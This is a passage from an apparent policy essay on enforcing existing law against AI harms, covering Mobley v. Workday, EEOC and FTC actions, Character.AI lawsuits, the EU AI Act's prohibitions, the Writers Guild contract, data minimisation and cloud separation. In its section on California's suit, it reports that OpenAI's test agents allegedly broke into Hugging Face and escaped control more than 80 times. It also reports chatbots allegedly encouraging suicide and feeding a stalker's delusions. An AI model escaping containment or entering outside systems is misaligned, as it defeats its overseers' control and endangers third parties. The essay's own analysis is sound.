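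1. The applicant identifies a particular employment practice and proves that it causes significantly worse results for Black applicants.
2. The employer then has to prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory method would have served the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt it.

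The first stage is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 white and 200 Black accountants applied, and the software passed 300 of the white and 36 of the Black applicants to a recruiter. The pass rates are 30% and 18%, so Black applicants passed at 60% of the white rate. Federal agencies have treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign since 1978. The gap is also about 3.5 standard deviations, more than courts usually require to rule out chance.

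For this calculation, however, the accountant needs every applicant's race and the ranking the software gave them. The employer and the vendor hold the rankings, but possibly nobody has a complete record of applicants' race. She also has to show that the software caused the gap, although recruiters may have overruled it in some cases and ignored it in others. The statute helps a little, because the court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if she can prove that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

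Opacity can hurt the employer at the second stage, when it has to justify a score it may not understand. This is close to the framework's proposal for companies generally, but the employer doesn't have to justify anything until the applicant gets through the first stage. At the third stage, the applicant needs access to the software itself. An expert with access can change one input and rerun the same applications, which nobody can do with a human recruiter.

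Even if an applicant wins, Title VII allows damages for distress or to punish the employer only when the discrimination was intentional. A disparate-impact claim can yield only back pay and a court order, and the money is often too little to cover the experts' fees. In practice, applicants therefore need either a government agency or thousands of fellow plaintiffs.

### Two federal cases that ended in 2023

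The EEOC's first settlement over automated hiring was an unusually easy case because the applicant had clearer evidence of age discrimination than most get. iTutorGroup, which taught English online to students in China, hired tutors in the United States. In 2020 it rejected a woman almost immediately after she gave her real date of birth. According to HR Dive, she applied again about a day later with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview.

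The EEOC (2022) announced on 5 May that it was suing iTutorGroup, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The EEOC (2023) reported that iTutorGroup agreed in September 2023 to pay $365,000 and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants, which comes to at most about $1,800 each. The company denied the allegations and had already stopped hiring American tutors. If it starts again, it must invite the rejected applicants to interviews. The settlement also bars it from asking applicants for their birth dates, and the EEOC will monitor it for at least five years.

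The applicant waited more than three years for this result, even though the alleged rule was a simple age cutoff. A model that learns to favor recent graduates might exclude mostly the same people without using their dates of birth. An applicant would not expose this exclusion by changing only her birth date.

The FTC's order against Rite Aid in December 2023 concerned a less transparent system. The commission treated the pharmacy chain's use of face recognition as an unfair practice because the chain had not taken reasonable precautions against false matches. Customers could hardly have avoided the injury, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from doing so. Only an agency with the power to demand records was likely to find out how the system worked. The FTC also did not have to prove that Rite Aid had meant to discriminate.

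Besides imposing the five-year ban, the commission ordered Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them. It did not fine the company, and the people whom staff had followed or searched received nothing. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, more than three years before the order.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a personnel software company, and received no offers. He sued Workday in 2023. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let him argue disparate impact on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling lets applicants bring one case against a vendor instead of hundreds against its customers.

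In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age discrimination claim. She reasoned that the main question was whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on people over 40, and that the same evidence could settle it for all of them. More than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026.

Workday then tried to have the age claim thrown out, arguing that the federal ban on age discrimination does not let job applicants claim disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but Lin rejected it in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). In the same ruling she dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because the complaint included no facts about how the software disadvantaged disabled people. Those facts are hard for an applicant to get before a court orders the company to hand over its records.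 Workday says its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability.

A court order does not always produce the evidence either. On 1 June 2026, Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company that tests its software for discrimination through its lawyers can therefore, at least in some circumstances, withhold the results from people who say it discriminated against them.

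On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined.

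The company's best argument is that the plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the software doesn't obviously explain the rejections. But most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and these accounts come from people who joined a lawsuit, so the comparison cannot rule out a smaller effect. Measuring such an effect would require the missing age data.

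The plaintiffs may be partly responsible for the difficulty. In January 2026 Lin said there were signs that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". She is due to hear Workday's latest motions on 9 March 2027, about four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### Federal policy after January 2025

The agencies' 2023 promise depended heavily on who led them. On 23 April 2025, almost two years after the joint statement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* names the EEOC and the Justice Department, both signatories of the statement, as targets of the order. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The agency best able to obtain the software's records would therefore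 no longer pursue the claim that best fits the accountant's case.

The president's order did not repeal Title VII, so she can still sue. Mobley's case continued for the same reason. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reported that the charitable arm of AARP, the retirees' organisation, supported his case. In her March 2026 ruling, Lin even relied partly on the EEOC's long-standing view that applicants could bring such claims.

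The FTC also changed direction. In December 2025, it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, after the White House told it to look for past orders that burdened AI companies. It still scrutinized AI companies on other issues, and in September 2025 demanded information from seven of them, including OpenAI and Character.AI, about chatbots that act as companions to children. Federal attention had moved from discrimination towards child safety.

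States took over some of the abandoned work. In July 2025, three months after the president's order, the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million disparate-impact settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over claims that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Connecticut has since made discrimination claims a little easier. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that from October 2026 employers there cannot use AI as a defence to such claims. Neither development helped applicants in states with less active attorneys general.

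Private plaintiffs also sued under laws that do not require statistics on race or age. One suit alleges that the hiring-software company Eightfold AI compiled secret reports on applicants from unverified sources and ranked the applicants by their "likelihood of success". The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, one of the statutes on the framework's list, which gives people the right to see and correct reports that others use to judge them. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could at least find out what the software had recorded about them.

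### Character.AI and the Section 230 question

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of them. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She claimed negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, which are all kinds of legal claim that existed long before chatbots.

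Accountable Tech and its partners had expected lawsuits like Garcia's, and they had expected companies to invoke Section 230. Character.AI instead cited free speech when it asked the court to dismiss the case. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and she allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product.

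A claim over a chatbot's output can also fail under ordinary law. Two days earlier, a Georgia judge had ruled for OpenAI in one of the first defamation suits over ChatGPT, which had generated a false accusation of embezzlement against a radio host. The host lost because he could not prove the elements of defamation, including fault and harm. The ruling did not rest on Section 230.

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, with no verdict against it. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. A settlement pays the family without creating a precedent, so other companies still don't know what the law requires of them.

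Kentucky sued the company that month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company. A state may continue a case to protect the public, but must wait with other creditors to collect any money.

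The company's assets included its users' conversations. State attorneys general objected to their sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that the buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The company, once valued at over $1 billion, was now worth less than a few large jury awards, so later victims may find little left to claim.

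### California's suit against OpenAI

California has also invoked general law against the type of danger that the frontier proposals addressed. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither written for AI.

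The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped. This is a consumer-protection argument that a company misdescribed its safety practices, so California can make it without establishing how dangerous advanced AI is in general.

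The other is the law of public nuisance, which lets officials act against conditions that endanger or interfere with the lives of a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million, 19 years after the suit began. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to extend it to opioid sales and threw out a $465 million judgment. OpenAI can argue that each break-in is over. California will presumably reply that the danger continues, since OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

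The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. It would owe far more if the court counted every misled customer. But the injunction Bonta wants against risky testing may matter more than any penalty.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). That is a fair political objection, since Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models also entered outside systems during tests, but it is a weak legal defence. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond to a complaint, so in early December the case was still at its first stage and the allegations were unproven.

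Other states are using similar laws against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman personally in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, four of the ten counts accuse the defendants of deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. The other six rely on the law of public nuisance, product liability, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI explain the Hugging Face incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

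### Acting after the harm, at an official's discretion

A supporter of licensing would object that in every one of these cases, enforcement came after something had gone wrong. Deterrence partly answers that objection. Character.AI restricted teenagers' use after families had sued but before any verdict, which may have protected other children. But no lawsuit can undo a death, and a payment of $1,800 per applicant will not deter a large employer.

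California's case shows that enforcement can start before a catastrophe, since an injunction against dangerous testing would prevent future break-ins. But the state still needed an incident to alert it. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and Bonta's office learned of the 80 losses of control only by asking afterwards. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The disclosure duties and audits that Anderljung and colleagues proposed would have given a regulator a better chance of finding the problem earlier.

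Another serious weakness of the principle is that it depends on officials, as the EEOC's retreat shows most clearly. Bonta's record shows how much discretion an official has. In September 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide, he met Altman and said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later he accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety.

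A licensing agency would have the same problem, because a president who can redirect the EEOC could also appoint a lenient licensing chief. Enforcement of existing laws is partly protected because many people can start a case. State attorneys general come from both parties, with Republicans in Florida and Kentucky and Democrats in California and Massachusetts, and private plaintiffs can sue without them. For example, one woman sued OpenAI for negligence, design defect and failure to warn, alleging that ChatGPT had fed a stalker's delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

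Accountable Tech and its partners were right that existing law would be available sooner than a new agency. By November 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI bill, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the groups were too optimistic about how quickly enforcement would work, especially against discrimination by opaque software. Private plaintiffs can continue when federal officials lose interest, but they are the least able to find out what the software did. Mobley and the 15,000 others still do not have the applicants' ages, even though a judge is willing to hear them and their legal theory has survived three years of challenges.

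## Bright-line prohibitions on uses, data and market power

The second principle of the zero-trust framework from Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and EPIC calls for bright-line rules, which forbid a defined act outright. Such rules could simplify lawsuits like Derek Mobley's, in which his lawyers have spent more than three years trying to prove that Workday's software discriminates. If Congress had forbidden employers to let software reject applicants on its own, lawyers in such a case could instead ask whether a person made the decision.

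Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules from standards, which set a general duty and leave a judge or an official to decide afterwards whether someone met it. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out that rules cost more to write and less to apply, because legislators settle in advance what judges would otherwise have to settle in every case. Suppose a rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard but saves $50,000 in legal and expert fees in each dispute. The savings cover the extra cost after 20 disputes, a small number for software that screens millions of people.

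Rules are also harder to evade with paperwork. A company accused of taking unreasonable risks can produce a risk assessment, ethics committee minutes and a consultant's report, and a big company can produce more of them than a small one. Such documents don't help a driver caught doing 45 in a 30 zone. But rules are less accurate. The speed limit catches a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road at dawn and misses one who does 29 in thick fog. A company can also redesign its product to fall just outside the definition.

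The frontier proposals also involved a choice between rules and standards, since a licensing threshold based on computing power is a rule and one based on capabilities is closer to a standard. The three groups clearly preferred rules. Ben Winters of EPIC told CyberScoop that companies needed "specific bright-line rules about what they can and can't do". Jesse Lehrich, a co-founder of Accountable Tech, dismissed as fiction the idea that AI is "so uniquely complex, transformational, and fast-evolving that it cannot be regulated".

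### Audits, and who pays for them

Accountable Tech and its partners were particularly suspicious of regimes built on audits, which large technology companies increasingly favoured. They objected most to first-party audits, in which a company examines itself, and second-party audits, in which it pays a contractor to examine it. They thought such regimes might be "strong on paper" but would make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

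They do not explain the mechanism, but it is easy to infer. The company picks the auditor, decides which products and data the auditor may see, and chooses whether to hire the same firm next year, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose a customer. The company may also be able to keep the results private, as Workday has done with its bias tests.

New York City began enforcing an audit law for hiring software five weeks before the framework came out. Employers there may not screen applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace a person's judgement. Employers decide for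 themselves whether their tools do, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company without a published audit is breaking the law. Even if an audit finds a large gap between races, this law does not stop the employer from using the tool.

The three groups wanted independent auditors to check each system every year after release, with full access to the system and its data. But they did not want auditors to decide whether a company may use AI to read its employees' emotions.

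### The banned uses and Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Accountable Tech and its partners list five uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights:

- emotion recognition, or any other use of biometrics (measurements of the body or of how it moves) to infer a person's psychological state;
- predictive policing;
- remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example with face recognition in public spaces;
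- social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and treats them accordingly;
- fully automated hiring, firing and management, including the management of independent contractors.

They would also forbid three uses of generative AI: spreading sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, deceiving people to keep them from voting, and impersonating someone for gain or to do harm. Congress came closest to adopting an item from these lists in April 2025, when it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

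The European Union went further. Article 5 of its AI Act, a much wider law, forbids some uses altogether and has applied since 2 February 2025. It began with eight prohibitions and now has ten.

| What Article 5 forbids | Limits and exceptions | Closest item in the zero-trust framework |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people so as to distort their behaviour | Applies only where significant harm results or is likely | Bans on deceiving voters and on impersonation |
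| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation to distort behaviour | Same threshold of harm | None |
| Social scoring | Applies only where people suffer disproportionate treatment, or treatment unrelated to the context the data came from | Ban without exceptions |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality | Ban on all predictive policing |
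| Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Companies may still collect pictures of particular people | Limits on biometric data |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses | Ban in every setting |
| Sorting people by biometrics to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data | Limits on biometric data |
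| Live remote biometric identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims, missing people and suspects in serious crimes; specific threats, such as a terrorist attack | Ban on all remote biometric identification |
| Making realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of a real person (since 2 December 2026) | Explicit consent | Ban on spreading such images |
| Generating child sexual abuse material (since 2 December 2026) | None | None |

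Of the framework's five uses, only automated hiring is entirely absent from Article 5. The EU classes hiring tools as high-risk, so employers may use them if the tools meet certain requirements.

On the other four, the framework is much stricter, as the American cases show. Detroit police found Porcha Woodruff by searching with an image from recorded video. The framework's ban on remote identification would probably have stopped them, but Article 5 would not have, because it forbids only live identification. Article 5 also would not have stopped Rite Aid from scanning its customers' faces, although European data-protection law might have. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the police ban does not cover organisations that look for criminals on their own behalf.

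The ban on emotion recognition has similar gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that it applies only in the workplace and in education. A call centre may therefore use software to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not in its employees'. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, so an employer may still infer an employee's mood from what she writes, though not from how she types.

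Article 5's rules contain many standards that require judgement. A regulator has to decide whether harm was significant or a penalty disproportionate, and bright-line rules are supposed to avoid such decisions. In its guidelines, which run to more than 130 pages and do not bind the courts, the Commission says that every application of Article 5 needs a "case-by-case assessment". The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the phrase in *Prohibited practices*. The EU has forbidden some practices outright, but companies can still dispute whether their products fall under the bans.

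### Enforcement and the ban on "nudification" apps

The first eight prohibitions took effect 18 months before the rules for enforcing them, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the prohibitions, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

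In September the Danish digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in industries including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Lab incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, companies at the centre of the frontier proposals, attracted more notice. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described them as the first test of the rules' enforcement.

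The Commission's report was its first review of the list of bans. Officials examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly from the news. About a fifth either fell under Article 5 or seemed comparably serious. Most member states saw no reason to change the list so soon, and just over a tenth of the 547 people and organisations that answered a public consultation wanted to add to it. Several asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration control. The Commission replied that it had no evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect migrants, but those rules had not yet taken effect.

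The review found one clear gap. The ban on manipulation did not cover software that makes naked pictures of real people, because the software does not manipulate its victims into doing anything. Specific rules often leave gaps like this. A judge applying a general standard against seriously abusive AI could have condemned these apps at once, but regulators applying Article 5 had to wait for an amendment.

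The EU adopted the amending law on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and the two new bans applied from 2 December. One covers realistic intimate or sexual material showing an identifiable person without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

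This ban is a bright-line rule for an app whose only purpose is undressing people, but it works more like a standard for a general image generator. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the ban partly depends on whether the provider has taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures", such as filtering its training data or blocking certain requests. The difference matters for products such as Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X, whose sexualised images had led regulators in Brussels, London and Dublin to open investigations. The company will be able to produce documents about its safeguards, and regulators will have to decide whether those safeguards were good enough.

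On the day the bans took effect, the European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services. It also published draft guidelines on the bans, with comments open until January 2027, so companies had to comply before the guidelines were final.

The same amending law is a fairly good test of the three groups' claim that rules are quicker. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards and other guidance that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. A ban needs much less preparation. The new prohibitions took effect less than five months after adoption, whereas the high-risk duties will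 apply more than three years after the Act became law. But the postponement was also a political concession to industry, and legislators can postpone a ban too if enough companies object.

### A tired driver, a missing child and a recruiter in a hurry

The framework from Accountable Tech and its partners would probably make it illegal for a haulage company to install cab cameras that sound an alarm when a driver's eyes stay closed too long, though few people would call this oppressive. Whether or not tiredness counts as a "psychological state", the framework would also forbid employers to process biometric data in workplaces, with no exception for safety. The EU, by contrast, has required makers of new cars and lorries to fit drowsiness warnings since July 2024, although many of these systems monitor steering rather than the driver's face.

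Article 5 of the AI Act permits the haulage company's camera because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, and not as an emotion. The exception therefore depends on separating physical states from mental ones. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that a tool to detect burnout or depression at work remains illegal, even if the employer says it is for the employees' wellbeing. But a camera may not reliably distinguish a bored driver from a tired one, so an employer who wanted to know who was bored could buy a "fatigue" system and read its reports. A narrower exception, such as one for devices that warn the driver and store nothing, would be easier to enforce.

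In a harder case, the police want to search live video from every railway station in a city for the face of a missing six-year-old girl. The framework would forbid the search. Article 5 allows it if the country has passed a law permitting such searches, a judge or an independent authority has approved this one, and the police limit it to a certain area and time. Even an urgent search is illegal in a country without such a law.

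These distinctions produce odd results in some cases. In some member states, police search for a missing, confused pensioner under an administrative procedure rather than as law enforcement. The Commission says that the ban then does not apply and that general data-protection law governs the search. It also regards uploading the girl's photograph to a program that searches for matching faces online as targeted and therefore lawful. But a company that had already scraped millions of faces from social media so that it could return matches in seconds would have broken the ban on untargeted scraping.

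The best argument for having no exceptions is practical. A city cannot start a live search for one child unless it has already installed the cameras and bought the software. Once it has them, everyone else's protection depends on the exceptions staying narrow, and a future government can widen them after a terrible crime. But without an exception, some children would be found later or not at all. Accountable Tech and its partners do not discuss this trade-off. Because the child also has rights, this is a serious omission in a proposal that frames the issue as one of human rights.

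The recruiter example shows the opposite problem, where the ban covers too little. An employer receives 1,000 applications, and its software recommends rejecting 900. A recruiter spends ten seconds on each recommendation before clicking "approve", or two and a half hours in total. The ban no longer applies because the hiring is not fully automated, although the software has in effect made almost every decision. Yet the ban would cover a hospital's harmless system for automatically rejecting applicants for surgical posts who have no medical licence.

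The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023, in a data-protection case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. EU law gives people some protection against decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and SCHUFA could say that it only produced a number and that the bank decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. This closes the loophole, but courts must now judge how much the bank relied on the score, not just whether it made the final decision. Under a similar test, Mobley's lawyers would need evidence of how much recruiters relied on Workday's scores, and Workday and its customers hold that evidence.

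### The Writers Guild contract of 2023

Hollywood's writers found another way to deal with the nominal human. The Writers Guild of America ended its strike in September 2023, after 148 days, with a contract that set rules on AI without any help from a legislature. Its main terms were these:

- AI cannot count as a writer, and what it produces does not count as source material when the guild decides who gets credit for a script.
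- A studio cannot make a writer use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The guild kept its right to argue that studios may not train AI on writers' work.

The contract lets studios use AI, but they must ignore a chatbot's draft when they work out a writer's fee. Without this term, a studio might save money by having a chatbot write a script and hiring somebody to fix it, because a rewrite normally pays less than an original screenplay. Hanna and Bender had complained that employers were hiring people at lower pay to correct a machine's output, and the term removes most of the reason for doing so. It works better than a ban on fully automated writing would have, since a studio could have satisfied such a ban by paying somebody to change a few lines.

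Bargaining has other advantages. The writers knew how studios might use AI against them, and if a studio breaks the contract, the guild can take it to arbitration without waiting for a government agency. The studios also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year to discuss how they were using AI, so the guild does not have to rely only on what its members notice.

But these terms protect only people with a strong union. About 11,500 guild members went on strike, and the industry could not make most scripted television without them. The Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI had no comparable power, and job applicants cannot bargain with an employer that has not hired them. The contract also ran only until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain again within three years, and it left the question of training open. A statute covers people who cannot strike and stays in force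 until legislators repeal it.

### Limits on personal data

Accountable Tech and its partners also wanted to cut off much of the personal data that companies feed into AI. The main tool is data minimisation, which limits the collection and use of personal data to what is strictly needed to provide a requested service. For example, a woman who asks a navigation app for directions to a clinic has to reveal her location. Under this rule, the app could use it to direct her there, but the company could not sell a record of the visit to an insurer or use that record to train a model that predicts who is ill.

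The groups would apply this limit to all sensitive data, as defined in a bipartisan 2022 privacy bill, and prohibit most other reuse of personal data and most sharing with third parties. They would ban biometric data entirely in education, workplaces, housing and hiring. They would also ban surveillance advertising, which tracks what people do in order to target ads at them.

They were concerned with competition as well as privacy. They attributed the dominance of the big technology companies largely to the data they had collected, which no start-up can match. On this view, newcomers would have a better chance against Google if it could not reuse two decades of searches and emails in each new product. That is plausible for products that depend on knowing the user, such as advertising or a personal assistant. It is less convincing for large language models, which developers train mostly on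 text from the public internet. The 2022 bill did not cover most publicly available information, so developers could probably have kept scraping it. Data minimisation might even help a company that runs many services, because such a company legitimately needs far more data than a start-up with one app.

Like Article 5, this rule contains a standard that requires judgment, because what is "strictly necessary" depends on the service, and the company designs the service. A navigation app does not need data about a user's visit to a clinic last month, but an assistant advertised as remembering everything about its user arguably does.

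The ban can also conflict with the groups' aims. Applicants need data on race or age to prove discrimination, and Mobley's lawyers still lack it. If employers may collect only what they need to fill the job, that data may never exist. Legislators can solve this with an exception for bias testing. According to Orrick, the EU's amending law of July 2026 made it easier for companies to process personal data to detect bias.

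The 2022 bill passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 but never reached the full House. The idea survived in the states, including Maryland, where a law that took effect in October 2025 limits the collection of sensitive data to what is "strictly necessary" for a product or service the consumer requested. This is almost exactly what the framework proposed. In Europe, online platforms may no longer target advertisements at children by profiling them, or at anyone based on sensitive data such as religion or health.

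### Separating cloud computing from AI

The framework's most radical proposal is a structural separation, a ban on one company owning both key infrastructure and a business that depends on it. Congress imposed one on the railways in 1906. Some railways owned coal mines and could favour their own coal over that of other mines that had no other way to reach their customers, so the law stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Accountable Tech and its partners saw cloud computing in the same way. AI developers need enormous computing power, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the market for renting it out. The groups wanted to stop such companies from owning all or part of any large-scale commercial AI.

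They also wanted to bar dominant platforms from favouring their own or their partners' AI products, and from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers. Because these rules govern conduct, officials have to catch a company breaking them. The usual argument for separation is that a company that owns no AI products has no reason to break them.

The groups also expected separation to slow the race between AI companies. They believed each of the three cloud companies was rushing unsafe products to market for fear of losing the advantage of being first. The stakes were unusually high for them because customers who chose a company's AI were likely to rent its computers too. This account fits the events of early 2023, when Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing. Google's promotional material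 contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Microsoft's chatbot insulted some users within days. If Microsoft had only rented out computers, it would have earned much the same whichever chatbot won, and could have let others take the risk of going first.

Companies without a cloud business also race, which weakens the argument. OpenAI started the race with ChatGPT, and Meta, which rents out almost no computing power, has released one model after another. Independent laboratories might be under even more pressure to release quickly, because they have no profitable search engine or online shop to fund another six months of testing. A cloud company that owned no AI would still want laboratories to train the largest models they could, because it would be selling them the computing time.

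Separation would probably slow the race mainly by reducing the laboratories' funding, though the groups did not give this as a reason for it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic. If the law had forbidden those investments, the laboratories would have had to find the money elsewhere, and they might well have trained smaller models or trained them later.

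The cloud companies instead bought more of the industry. Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic in September 2023, less than seven weeks after the framework came out, and Google increased its stake in the company that autumn. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Congress never passed a separation law for cloud computing.

The British competition authority examined all three partnerships and decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation. The FTC did not try to undo them, though its staff reported in January 2025 that the deals gave cloud companies some influence over the laboratories and required the laboratories to spend much of the money on their investors' computers.

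The EU's Digital Markets Act already had conduct rules close to those the framework demanded. It forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products above others' or using business customers' private data to compete with them. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether the Act should also cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, though this would not require either company to give up its AI business.

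The American government came closest to the groups' proposal in its search case against Google. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google as an investor would help its larger rivals, and in March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying it might have unintended consequences. Anthropic's objection was reasonable, since an order against Google alone would have left Microsoft free to keep backing OpenAI. A law covering all three cloud companies would have avoided that problem, but only Congress could have passed one.

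## Making companies prove that their systems are not harmful

Accountable Tech and its partners would not have banned most of the AI products they discuss, so someone would have to determine whether each one was safe enough to sell. The third principle of their zero-trust framework makes this the company's job, requiring it to prove at each phase of a system's life that the system is not harmful.

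Burden of proof is the duty to supply convincing evidence. It matters most when the evidence is poor, because whoever carries the burden then loses. In arguments about AI, the phrase runs together four questions that legislators have to answer separately:

1. Who has to produce the evidence?
2. How strong does it have to be?
3. Who judges it?
4. What happens if it is inconclusive?

American law on drugs and dietary supplements shows how much it matters who bears the burden of proof. Before a company may sell a new drug, it must convince the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, and if the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. A company that sells a dietary supplement generally doesn't have to prove anything beforehand, and since 1994 the FDA has had to show that a supplement is unsafe. In 1997 the agency proposed restrictions on ephedra, a herbal stimulant linked to heart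 attacks and strokes, but it did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004.

### The same evidence with the burden on either side

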